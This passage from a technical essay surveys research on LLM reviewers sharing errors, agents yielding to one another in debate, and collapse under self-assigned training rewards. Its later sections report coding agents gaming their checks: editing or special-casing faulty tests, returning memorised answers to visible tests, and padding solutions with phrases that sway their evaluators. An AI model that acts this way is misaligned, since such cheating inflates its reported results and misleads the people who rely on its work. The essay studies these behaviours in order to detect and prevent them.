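The arithmetic for agreeing web pages also applies to reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in the shop's patches, only 0.8% of the faults get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they all miss the same faults.

Real reviewers probably fall in between. Suppose that of every 100 faults, 10 are in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and each reviewer misses 10 of the other 90 at random. One reviewer lets 20 faults through, two let about 11 through, and three or more let about 10 through. After the second reviewer, almost all further improvement has to come from shrinking the shared blind spot.

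A reviewing model can share many of the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, so choosing a reviewer from a different company may not make errors much more independent. However, the questions were largely multiple-choice, where one wrong option is often especially tempting.

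Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave the same wrong answers to some hard science questions, although the sample had only 46 questions.

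A different model can still help as a reviewer, because rejecting someone else's wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this with 37 models on nine sets of questions. They defined a reviewer's gain as

gain = P(right | accepted) − P(right)

For example, suppose 80 of 100 patches are right, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. It accepts 86 patches, of which 76, or 88.4%, are right, a gain of 8.4 points over accepting every patch. If the reviewer instead accepts 90% of the wrong patches because it shares the agent's mistakes, the gain is only 0.9 points.

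Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models reviewed their own answers and the largest when they reviewed answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-review helped least with models trained to reason at length, and 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers showed signs that the model had already checked its work.

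### Scores that rise while the work doesn't

Repeated revision gives an agent many chances to find whatever its judge overrates. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each play both author and judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, and the author rewrote it. Three people rated every version without seeing any other version from the same sequence.

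With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, but the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both the judge's scores and the human ratings kept improving. GPT-4 also gave higher scores than people did, but the gap was smaller, and the human ratings improved in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. The conversation they shared seems to have mattered at least as much. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so sharing a model can't be the whole explanation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also stopped being statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds.

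Later evidence is less direct. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic showed a similar divergence, but its weights were changing. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently, much like the essays that kept improving only in grammar. Neither result shows whether current models would still inflate essay scores as GPT-3.5 did. Even so, a designer can guard against this with little effort by having a copy of the model that has seen none of the earlier rounds score the first and last versions separately.

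### Agents that yield to one another

In a group discussion, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) extends the idea of sycophancy to such groups. A debater may give up a correct answer to match the others, and a judge may repeat a polished argument that contains substantive errors. Agents can also change their answers for reasons other than conformity, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that see other agents' answers with agents that reconsider alone. It also cites earlier work in which a majority vote taken before any discussion accounted for much of the gain usually credited to debate.

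Carro and colleagues studied conformity in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acting as judges, each instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, 53.8% of minority judges adopted the majority's answer. Minority judges abandoned a right answer more often (25.8%) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%), which conflicts with the premise that truth has the advantage.

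Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different judges, but in panels of seven copies of the same judge, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas and included other models that may have been better judges, so diversity may not explain all of the difference.

Prompts alone do not easily stop agents from yielding to each other. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising agents a reward for being correct did not reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when they corrected their work separately than when they discussed it without guidance. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion after a debate did not improve human judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Collecting verdicts separately and then counting them is simpler and seems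 safer. The reviewers' written reasons are still useful, but they should go to whoever makes the final decision, and other reviewers should not see them before voting.

### Making a review informative

A designer with two reviews to run should probably get one of them from a different model family. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another model found 56.7%. But the combination did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Opus as a reviewer.

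Song's paper has not been peer reviewed, and the raw outputs of the same-model reviews no longer exist. Testing with planted errors may also understate the benefit of using a reviewer from a different model family, because such errors don't come from the generator's own misconceptions.

A better model can't make up for missing evidence. The stronger judge in Park and Choi's pilot read every file and still accepted changes that reduced signups. For the refund patch, the reviewer should receive the tax authority's guidance and some real orders directly, rather than through the agent's summary. It should also be able to run the patch, so it can calculate a disputed total instead of deciding which argument sounds better.

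Each objection should cite the faulty line of code, an order that triggers the fault, and the expected and actual totals. A program can then run the order and confirm that the quoted line exists, which would expose invented quotations like those Kenton and colleagues observed. It can't confirm the expected total, which has to come from the guidance or from a person.

The reviewer must also be allowed to report no fault, because a critic that has to object every time will eventually send the agent to fix working code. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is more accurate than the judge alone, and whether the judge verifies what the critic writes. The shop could do this with old patches whose results it knows, including plenty that worked, and count both the faults the reviewers miss and the good patches they reject.

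## Training on self-assigned rewards, and how much ground truth prevents collapse

A wrong verdict does more lasting harm in training than in the review of a single patch. Developers still have good reason to let a model judge its own outputs, because correct answers are expensive to collect and a model can score millions of outputs without them. A common method is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and training rewards the attempts that match the most common answer.

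### Why self-assigned rewards strengthen existing beliefs

Suppose the shop's developers train the model on a single refund question. In 60% of its attempts, the model leaves out the sales tax and gets the wrong total. In the other 40%, it gets the right one. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before a round of training and p′(y) the probability afterwards. As in RLHF, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving:

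Σ p′(y) r(y) − β Σ p′(y) ln[p′(y)/p(y)]

At the maximum, r(y) − β ln[p′(y)/p(y)] has the same value for every answer, which gives

p′(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority voting, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer (its probability divided by that of everything else) by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and each round starts from the result of the last, the odds of the wrong total go from 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1. The table shows the corresponding percentages, and what happens if a checker with the right total assigns the reward instead.

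| Answer and source of reward | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, majority vote | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Right total, majority vote | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| Right total, checker | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |

Majority voting would have raised the 60% answer by the same amounts if it had been right, because the vote contains no information about which answer is true. A checker provides that information, but it can only reward right answers that the model produces. If the model gets the right total in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts includes a right answer only about 8% of the time.

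Real training takes only a small step towards each of these optimal points. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the probability of the initial majority answer still approaches 1, provided that the majority never changes and every update strengthens it. They call this sharpening. Other self-assigned rewards have much the same effect. If the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer, the formula with β = 1 squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. The 60% answer then rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

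Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding any knowledge. Suppose the model answers 100 refund questions. On 70 of them, 60% of its attempts are right. On the other 30, 40% are right and the rest all give the same wrong answer. A single attempt is right 54% of the time on average (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%). After complete sharpening, the model is always right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30, so its accuracy is 70%. The shop could have reached the same 70% without training by taking a majority vote on each question. Sharpening therefore explains why accuracy rises at first and why it should stop rising, but not why it would fall afterwards.

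### The rise and the fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on answers chosen by majority vote among the model's own attempts matched or even beat training on the true answers. Later, the attempts agreed with one another more and more, so the reward kept rising while accuracy declined.

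They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave its own tokens, and all four failed. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Every extra token lowers that product, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the answer, and the model lowered the average by padding its answers with predictable repetition. The fourth, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all possible next tokens as equally likely. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded the most slowly.

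Poor settings don't seem to explain the collapse. He and colleagues varied four settings for the five rewards, and training eventually degraded under nearly every combination. When they combined everything that had improved stability, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

According to the paper's abstract, the timing of collapse is determined by the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, rather than by engineering choices. There is good evidence that the prior matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200, while a Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning remained stable throughout the run. But the claim about engineering choices seems too strong, since smaller batches and more attempts per problem brought collapse forward in the paper's own results. The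 order in which different models collapsed stayed roughly the same.

He and colleagues suggest using this order to choose models for further training. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training on true answers, and finding the collapse point took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They describe the method as needing no true answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards match those the true answers would have given, which can't be measured without them. A developer who lacks true answers would need some other sign of collapse.

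They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured. It corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. These results are close to what the derivation predicts for a single problem.

### How collapse spreads between problems

In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds and got the same result. They suggest that a model with only a few problems memorises isolated answers and otherwise changes little. Consistent with this, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

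Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. In Ding's mathematical model, there are N problems with two possible answers each, and the log-odds of one answer on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or format. The strength of this shared influence is λ. Suppose the model makes three attempts at each problem and gives one of the answers with probability p. A majority vote then pushes the log-odds by F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) on average, towards whichever answer is ahead. If η is the learning rate and F̄ the average push over all problems, then

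dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² F̄

With twice as many problems, each one gets half as much of the training, so it sharpens half as fast by itself. The shared term doesn't slow down, because every problem updates v. If half the problems push v in each direction, their effects nearly cancel at first, but random sampling leaves a small imbalance. This imbalance grows while most problems are still unsettled (p between about 21% and 79%). Problems that have settled outside this range resist the shared push.

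Collapse is therefore a race. If the individual problems settle quickly, each keeps its own answer. If there are too many of them, v has time to grow and drags them all to the same one. The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the initial imbalance, a the starting log-odds of the favoured answer, and F* the push at the edge of the undecided range. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the model starts with 62% confidence in its favoured answers, F(a) is 0.058 and F* is 0.096, so the threshold is about 510 problems. The simulations with these values, which were among those used to fit the 2.6, gave 536. Above the threshold, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model gave every problem the same answer. (The threshold is close to the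 512 problems in the experiments on Qwen3 only because of the choice of λ.)

Something similar may happen in real language models. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained by majority voting adds 109 and 33, gets 142, and then gives its final answer as 0. The arithmetic is correct, so the wrong final answer could come from a learned preference for giving the same answer to every question.

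Ding tested the theory on a small neural network that decides which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. The network never collapsed when it was built so that no parameter could shift all its answers together. Collapse returned when Ding put a shared parameter back, and nearly every run collapsed when that parameter was strong enough. This is fairly good evidence that the shared parameter causes collapse, at least in this network. The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Its best predictions, made from measurements before training, were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, about as good as always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

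Rewarding the model for keeping its answers balanced across problems stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the model settled on a different rule that was also unrelated to the task. Ding also suggests training in small groups of problems, or starting with those on which the model is already confident, but hasn't tried either.

For now, self-assigned rewards are safest on small training sets. He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of one competition, without the answers, and it improved on those problems and on another competition without collapsing. They also trained it on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on other problems. The model can't have learned the mathematics from those answers, so some of the gain must come from something else, such as more consistent formatting.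 An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are correct.

### The case for self-assigned rewards

Some researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for a model that uses its own log-probabilities as rewards. They measure how diffuse the starting model is with

κ = E[1/π(y* | x)]

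where π(y* | x) is the model's probability for its own most likely response y* to prompt x. If the favourite always has probability 60%, κ is about 1.7. If the model spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 responses, κ is nearly 1,000. For the hardest cases, the failure rate after a single round is at least of order √(κ ln|Π| / n), where n is the number of training samples and |Π| the number of models that training could choose from. With repeated rounds, the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

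The theorem is consistent with the experiments because it defines "failure" as the model giving its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less, whether or not that response is correct. A model that assigns 97% probability to the wrong refund total counts as a success. The theorem therefore describes the same sharpening as the table above, and supports self-reward only when the model's most likely answers are usually right.

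Zhang and colleagues try to make the reward harder to satisfy with a consistent wrong answer. In one version of their method, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each wording provides the label for the other. In a second version, a slowly changing average of the model's past weights provides the labels, so the model can't immediately change the standard by which training judges it. A third version combines the two. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved after training on about 14,100 mathematics problems:

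| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Self-certainty | 82.0 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 15.0 |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slowly changing teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Rephrasing and teacher | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

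The slowly changing teacher clearly works better than a plain majority vote. It also beats training on true answers on GSM8K, but true answers do better on the other three datasets, with the largest gap on the hardest one. We should expect roughly this pattern if self-reward brings out what a model already knows.

The rephrasing version still collapsed on this dataset, though it stayed stable on a smaller one. It also isn't fully self-supervised, because a 32-billion-weight model did the rephrasing. The version with only a teacher didn't collapse, but its published training curves end at about 300 steps, or fewer than three passes through the problems. The most stable runs of He and colleagues lasted about four passes, so the teacher might have delayed the collapse rather than prevented it. The derivation gives some reason to suspect this, because a slower teacher with the same wrong majority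 answer should eventually lead the model to the same collapse.

The model family also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen model that had extra training in mathematics. A more general Qwen model improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

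Rahman and colleagues think the difference is whether a model's written reasoning supports its answers. Llama learned its training answers quickly, but on mathematics its reasoning often didn't justify them, which suggests it had memorised them. To test this, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on 43,500 worked solutions. Majority voting then improved the model considerably. The same preparation with final solutions but no reasoning did not work.

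This result is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can do without ground truth. Rahman and colleagues kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so they had already used ground truth before the self-assigned rewards. A developer who has true answers for only some problems might reasonably use them for this earlier filtering.

### When checking is easier than solving

A majority vote adds nothing beyond the model's own answers, but having the model check its answers can add something if the task is much easier to check than to solve. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes a search, while checking one takes only arithmetic. The model proposed a solution, then judged whether it was correct in response to a separate prompt, and that judgment became the reward.

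This worked much better than a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered and the true success rate kept rising. The instruction-tuned version of the model started above 60% and reached more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts that He and colleagues tried.

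They count this as an external reward because it relies on how easy the task is to check, but it is still self-evaluation, since the same model solves the task and checks the answers. A few lines of code could check the answers perfectly, as with the easily checked problems of Stav and colleagues. We would learn more from a task that a model can check easily but a program can't.

### A model trained on its own judgement

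Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a more flexible kind of self-reward. After the model writes a solution, an evaluator receives the problem, the full solution, the final answer and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator replies "Yes". In the main experiment, the model was its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed during training.

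Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 30% on GSM8K and soon exceeded 90%, staying close to the scores of an identical model trained on the true answers. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests the same base model solved only 26% of GSM8K before training but 71% of MATH500, which is harder. The low starting score on GSM8K therefore probably reflects a problem such as formatting, and much of the training may have consisted of fixing it.

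Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy dropped sharply. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or to repeat the final answer many times, and the evaluator tended to agree with such statements. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic similarly learned to impersonate its judge.

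Keeping the evaluator fixed doesn't reliably prevent this. In shorter runs with fixed evaluators, accuracy peaked and then declined for two of the models used as judges. Rentschler and Roberts also tried using the average judgement of a panel as the reward. The panel consisted of the model itself and fixed copies of three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The model learned wording that most of the evaluators accepted. A panel that required every member to agree might be harder to exploit, but any phrase that all four accepted would still be rewarded.

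The remedy that worked was to give the evaluator the true answer for a small share of the problems. The question and the reward stayed the same, but for these problems the evaluator could compare the solution's answer with the correct one. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training when 10% of evaluations included the true answer. It declined only slightly at 1%, which is about one true answer in each batch of 96 prompts.

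### Verifiable and mixed rewards

Training entirely on true answers isn't completely safe either. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites work by Lin on collapse under a verifiable reward. Ding cites an analysis by Fan and colleagues, which found that training with true labels favours whichever kinds of solution happen to appear in each batch, and that the resulting narrowing can spread to related problems. Suppose the shop's model has two correct ways to compute a refund and uses one of them in 5% of its attempts. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that the rarer method doesn't appear, in which case only the common one earns a reward. Over many rounds the model may lose the rarer method, even though every reward was correct.

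A check on the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. Rentschler and Roberts trained models with the true answer already in the prompt, then tested them with a random answer in its place. Models rewarded for their final answers tended to argue for whatever answer they were given. When an evaluator model instead judged whether the solution led logically from the question to its answer, the trained model ignored the false answer and solved more than 80% of the problems.

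This suggests combining self-assigned rewards with ground truth. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about 1,600 short texts. One version earned a reward only for exactly matching the known answer. The other earned equally weighted rewards for an exact match and for judging that the text supported its answer. On a separate test with texts that contradict common knowledge, the mixed reward raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4%.

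On questions like those used in training, the mixed reward lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%. Most of this loss came from DROP, one of the eight datasets, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. DROP questions require readers to combine facts from a passage, so the correct answer may not appear in the text. Perhaps the judge treated such answers as unsupported. A rule-based check can keep a judge's reward tied to the facts, but the judge can still make the model less accurate if the question it is asked doesn't suit the task. The experiment didn't test the judge alone or include an extended run, so it doesn't show how much the exact-match reward protected against collapse.

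### How much ground truth is enough

This experiment is too limited to show that true answers for 1% of the training data are enough. Rentschler and Roberts tried only two shares, with one 4-billion-weight model, on school mathematics problems whose answers are all whole numbers and so are easy to compare. They published the results only as curves, and the slight decline at 1% might have continued in a longer run. Random or incorrect rewards also sometimes work about as well as true ones, and much of the research on this, including the anchoring experiment, uses Qwen models.

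A simple calculation shows why the necessary share should vary. Suppose a persuasive wrong solution earns G more reward than an honest right one when the evaluator doesn't have the true answer, and L less when it does. If the evaluator has the true answer for a share g of problems, and the model can't tell which ones, persuasion stops paying on average when gL > (1 − g)G, or

g > G / (G + L)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the evaluator without the answer gives a 99% probability of "Yes" to the persuasive solution and 90% to the honest one. With the answer, it gives 0.01% to the wrong solution and 99% to the right one. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, G is only 0.095 while L is 9.2, and the necessary share is about 1%. If the reward were the probability itself, G would be 0.09 and L 0.99, and the share would be 8.3%. A rare check can therefore have a large effect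 if failing it greatly reduces the reward. Rentschler and Roberts used the logarithm and, unlike many training methods, did not rescale each problem's rewards by their spread. This may be part of why so few true answers were enough, although they didn't test it.

The same inequality gives a much higher figure for the refund question at the start of this section. Under majority voting, the wrong total earns 1 and the right total earns 0, so G is 1. A checker reverses these rewards, so L is also 1. The right total therefore becomes more common only if the checker assigns more than half of the rewards for that question. Once it is the majority answer, majority voting rewards it too. So a small share of checker-assigned rewards may be enough to stop a mostly competent evaluator from accepting tricks, but correcting a mistaken belief could take a far larger share.

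Learning from other problems can lower this figure. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers in their training data with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models on the same subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles did worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong. The share of correct labels needed in that study depended on both the model and the subject.

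It is also unclear whether a share is the right thing to measure. One claim about closed loops is that they degrade unless every round includes some minimum share of outside evidence. Zenil and colleagues consider this too strong. In their simple model, each round mixes a share α of outside data with the model's own output, and the part of the original error that remains after t rounds is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_t)

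If outside evidence has a constant 1% share in each round, 37% of the error remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. If the shares shrink as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error still falls towards zero, with 1% left after 99 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error remains forever. The total amount of correction therefore matters more than the share in any one round. If outside evidence stops, the remaining error never goes away.

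This model assumes that the system otherwise copies itself faithfully. Self-assigned rewards are worse than copying because each round makes a mistaken majority answer more likely. Outside evidence then has to overcome this growing bias as well as the original error. Nobody seems to have measured how much outside evidence this takes across different models, tasks and reward scales. An experiment would need to vary the number of true answers separately from their share, and continue well past the point where accuracy levels off, because the runs that later collapsed also looked successful up to that point.

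## Keeping the check from being gamed

An outside check stops a model from simply rewarding its own beliefs, but the model can game the check instead. The shop's agent can fix refunds, change the forty tests, or write code that works only for those forty orders, and the tests will pass in all three cases.

Training an agent on the patches that pass a check favours whichever approach produces the most passes. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 attempts the agent takes a shortcut that always passes, and in the other 90 it honestly attempts a repair. If 20% of those repairs pass, they account for 18 of the 28 passing patches. If the fault is harder and only 2% of the repairs pass, about 10 of every 12 passing patches are shortcuts, and training on them would mostly teach the shortcut, even though the agent seldom took it.

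A sound check meets three conditions: the generator cannot write to it, cannot see all of it, and cannot pass it without doing the task. Designers can block write access, as Park and Choi did by running their simulator on a separate network. Hiding part of the check also withholds some feedback that an honest agent could use. The third condition is the hardest to meet because any finite set of tests leaves some inputs out. A test that expects the wrong output fails this condition completely, since only an incorrect program can pass it.

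### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts. R&D World reported all three estimates:

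| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although all three are based on the same runs. Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. No scoring rule can establish whether Sol could have finished those tasks honestly.

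### Visible and held-out tests

One way to detect a misleading score is to keep some tests hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 programming projects, from a small data reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The held-out tests combined those features as real users would, without adding requirements. For the shop, visible tests might cover refunds, discounts and gift cards separately, while a held-out test might refund part of a discounted order paid for with a gift card.

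Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the average gap was still 43 to 48 points, depending on how the system searched for better versions. The gap also grew with project size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. (The abstract gives the figure as 28 and describes it simply as growth in the gap.) The worst gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length predicts individual results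 poorly (R² = 0.21).

Calling all of this reward hacking seems wrong. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but did not share information, or from unusual cases the agent missed. An honest programmer of limited ability would leave the same kind of gap, and weaker models did have larger ones. The gap therefore measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, whatever the cause.

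In at least one clear exploit, an agent asked to build a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, produced something that only returned memorized answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had built a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search discarded it because its visible score was lower. Selecting on the held-out score would have kept the genuine compiler, though after many rounds of such selection the held-out tests would become a target too.

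Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues included tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points, and several others barely changed. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either. More tests seem to help when an agent is able to combine the features but has no signal that it needs to.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

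In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated cheating from lack of ability by building tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. They took 103 programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One version changed a single expected value, and the other added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test.

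GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the repairs with one changed value and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed value. Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code before it can get around a test. These rates come from tasks where honest success is impossible, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

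*Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested newer models on the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). In every case, the model cheated by writing an exception to satisfy the faulty test. Such an exception can't satisfy two conflicting tests, and no model passed the puzzles that had them. All of Sonnet's passes were therefore on the puzzles with one changed value, where its rate was 43%.

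Ghosh found little sign that repeated failures lead agents to cheat. Of 55 cheats, 16 were part of the first solution the agent wrote, before it had run any test. The number of consecutive failures beforehand predicted cheating no better than chance.

Findings differ on whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, while Ghosh found the highest rate in the middle model of the three. A model's cheating rate may depend more on how its developer trained it than on its general ability.

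### Defective tests

Impossible tests also occur by accident. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave three coding agents 154 contest problems, nine of which had defective tests. Some of these tests contradicted the problem statement, and others accepted only one of several valid answers. The table shows how often each agent wrote test answers into its program or changed the testing procedure:

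| Agent | 145 problems with sound tests | 9 problems with defective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22.2% |

The figures in the right-hand column represent four, three and two problems, so the ranking of the agents means little. The difference between the columns is much more convincing. The higher rates partly reflect bad tests, though, because on some of these nine problems the expected answer was an arbitrary choice among correct ones, and an agent could hardly pass without copying it.

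GPT-5 almost never cheated on Zhong and colleagues' puzzles when it had a full set of tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to copy an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. They also point out that correcting a faulty test may be what a user wants, even though it breaks an instruction not to touch the tests.

Automatically collected training tasks have many such defects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests that check something unrelated to the written task, and others that require a spelling mistake in the output. The team built a model judge to explore each task and decide whether its tests matched its instructions. The best version had 76% precision and 87% recall. Tasks that a model never solved were defective much more often than tasks it usually solved. Training on filtered tasks improved results on two of three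 benchmarks and left the third about the same. If the shop's agent keeps failing one test, someone should check the expected total before concluding that the repair is too difficult.

### Detecting cheats in finished work

Held-out tests and model judges make different mistakes. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, with a maximum of ten. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, three were rough approximations, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some incomplete solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

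GPT-5, reading the problem and the finished program, did better. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cheat. However, people mainly reviewed work that at least one automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that every method missed would probably not have counted as a miss. There were also only 12 confirmed cheats in total.

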